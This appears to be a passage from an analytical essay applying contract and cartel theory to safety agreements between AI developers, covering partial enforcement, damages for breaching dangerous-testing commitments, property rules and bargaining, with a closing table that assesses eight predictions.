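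Baker, Gibbons and Murphy model an employer that pays one bonus on a measure that a court can check and promises another for good work that only the employer and the worker can judge. The checkable measure usually differs a little from what the employer wants. Their working paper (1993) gives the example of Sears, which paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. A bonus for good judgement would help, but only if workers believe the employer will pay it. An employer that breaks this promise loses their trust and has to rely on the enforceable bonus alone. As the measure improves, the employer loses less by relying on that bonus, so it is more tempted to break the promise.

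Developers could run into this fallback effect. In the two-laboratory example, each laboratory earned 10 a quarter under the pact and 6 in a race, a defector earned 16, and the pact held if δ was at least 0.6. Suppose the two add an enforceable partial pact, under which both must report accidents and secure their models even if the rest of the agreement collapses. Racing is then less dangerous, so each earns 8 in a race instead of 6. The required δ rises to

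(16 − 10)/(16 − 8) = 0.75.

| Value of δ | Each earns per quarter without the enforceable part | Each earns per quarter with it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 6 | 8 |
| From 0.6 up to 0.75 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.75 or more | 10 | 10 |

The table assumes that the laboratories keep the full pact whenever they can sustain it. When δ is between 0.6 and 0.75, an apparently sensible safeguard leaves each of them 2 a quarter worse off. The safeguard also gives more patient laboratories less room for error. With δ at 0.9, they have to catch one breach in three instead of one in six, and the pact can survive at most a 17% chance of the contest ending, down from 33%.

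Enforcement can also be counterproductive because of the crowding out that Scott and Stephan discuss, which changes how people understand and respond to cooperation. The fallback effect does not depend on such a change and would occur even between two entirely selfish companies.

Partial enforcement helps when it does more than make a breakdown less harmful. If the enforceable part also stopped the most profitable breaches, so that a defector earned less than 13, the required δ would be below the original 0.6. It would be 0.5 if the enforceable part instead raised the value of keeping the full pact to 12 and left the defector's payoff at 16, perhaps because accident reports are more useful to laboratories that are also cooperating on research. Baker and colleagues also find that enforceable and informal terms sometimes reinforce each other. In their model, this happens when the enforceable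 contract alone remains unattractive, so that a better measure mainly makes the continuing relationship more valuable.

The safeguard may be worth having even when it endangers the pact, because its benefit is certain and a pact that fails at a δ of 0.74 was never very secure. Prediction 6 is misleading because it leaves out this trade-off. Before making part of a pact enforceable, developers should work out how doing so would change the payoff from breakdown as well as the payoff from cheating.

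### Why paying damages is not enough

Prediction 7, that breach with full damages can be efficient, is reasonable for small duties. If B sends A an accident report a week late and pays for the inconvenience, little harm is done. But the prediction is badly misleading for dangerous work.

Suppose B has promised A to test a new model for help with biological weapons. Skipping the tests would earn B an extra $20 billion but add a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $50 billion. Only $1 billion of that would fall on A. B could compensate A in full and keep $19 billion, so the breach is efficient for the two companies, even though the world as a whole has an expected net loss of $30 billion.

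Letting every victim sue would not solve the problem. Kornhauser and MacLeod explain that a company's liability generally stops at its own assets. If B is worth $500 billion, it expects to pay only 1% of that, or $5 billion, so it still appears to gain $15 billion from the breach. After the worst accidents, there may be no working court and few people left to compensate.

Damages can fail to deter a breach even when the breach injures nobody. Under the windfall clause, a proposed promise to share extreme AI profits, a developer would commit long before earning them. Suppose the promised share turns out to be worth $100 billion and the developer breaks its promise just before the profits arrive. An English court would then have to value profits that don't exist yet, and it awards nothing for a loss it considers too speculative. If the developer sees a 30% chance of having to pay in full, and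 expects $1 billion in legal fees either way, breaking the promise has an expected cost of $31 billion, compared with $100 billion for keeping it.

The other side might ask the court to order the developer to keep its promise. But a court may refuse if it thinks money is an adequate remedy, or if the developer has already sold the technology to a buyer acting in good faith. The contract could instead set a very large sum for breach, but a court might strike that out as a penalty. A panel of experts could value the loss better than a judge, but the developer would want sceptics on it.

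Maggi and Staiger found that in trade agreements, too, a government that may break a commitment and pay damages should always pay less than the injured exporter's full loss. Governments typically collect compensation by raising their own tariffs, which wastes some of its value. The alternative is a property rule, under which a party may break its promise only with the other's consent. In their model, a property rule tends to be better when compensation is costly to transfer, and worse when the benefits of keeping the promise are very uncertain.

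AI developers can hardly pay one another, which favours a property rule, but they are also unsure how much a given slowdown would achieve. That uncertainty may justify letting a developer pay to leave an ordinary commitment, but when a mistake could kill millions, it is a reason to require consent before the developer goes ahead. Someone who represents the public should give that consent, because a rival could sell its own. A regulator with power to stop the work would serve this purpose, and so would a charge that the developer has to pay before it starts instead of after an accident.

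### Whether the parties find the best deal

Prediction 8 is that parties bargain to the terms that maximise their joint gain. Cartels often fall short of this. In Levenstein and Suslow's survey, cartels failed most often because of bargaining problems and entry by outsiders, and very few studies found that a cartel raised prices to the level that was best for its members. In February 2005 the members of a wax cartel met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices. The next month Shell applied to the European Commission for leniency over the cartel.

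Developers will probably find bargaining harder still, because each knows more about its own next model than the others do and antitrust law limits what they can pay one another. Even if they found the terms that were best for all of them, they would test too little because they would ignore the effects on people outside the agreement. Prediction 8 is therefore misleading both as a forecast and as a standard for judging a pact. Developers are more likely to settle on terms that each can accept without payment, and someone else has to represent the public's interests.

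| Prediction | Assumption that fails | Verdict | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written terms track what the enforcer can verify | A court enforces the terms | Holds in altered form | What an outside observer can confirm, allowing for deliberate gaps |
| 2. Other promises hold only if the future outweighs the temptation | None, but the parties must expect a long enough future | Holds | The condition on δ, adjusted for slow detection and a contest that may end |
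| 3. Control of assets decides what the terms leave open | An owner can exclude others, which is doubtful for weights | Holds for chips and access | Chips in trust, written rights for evaluators, and a veto that its holder can't sell |
| 4. Parties renegotiate mutually harmful threats away | None | Holds | Penalties that the other members gain by enforcing |
| 5. Message games can stand in for verification | Someone collects the fines, and nobody retaliates or makes side deals | Misleads | Evaluators who report to every member |
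| 6. More verifiable information never hurts | The parties don't also rely on trust | Misleads | A check on how partial enforcement changes the payoffs from cheating and breakdown |
| 7. Breach with full damages can be efficient | The other party bears the whole loss, and the company in breach can pay for it | Misleads for dangerous work | Power to stop the work, or charges due before it starts |
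| 8. Parties bargain to the terms that maximise their joint gain | Money passes freely between the parties, and nobody else is affected | Misleads | Terms that each member accepts without payment, with someone representing the public |
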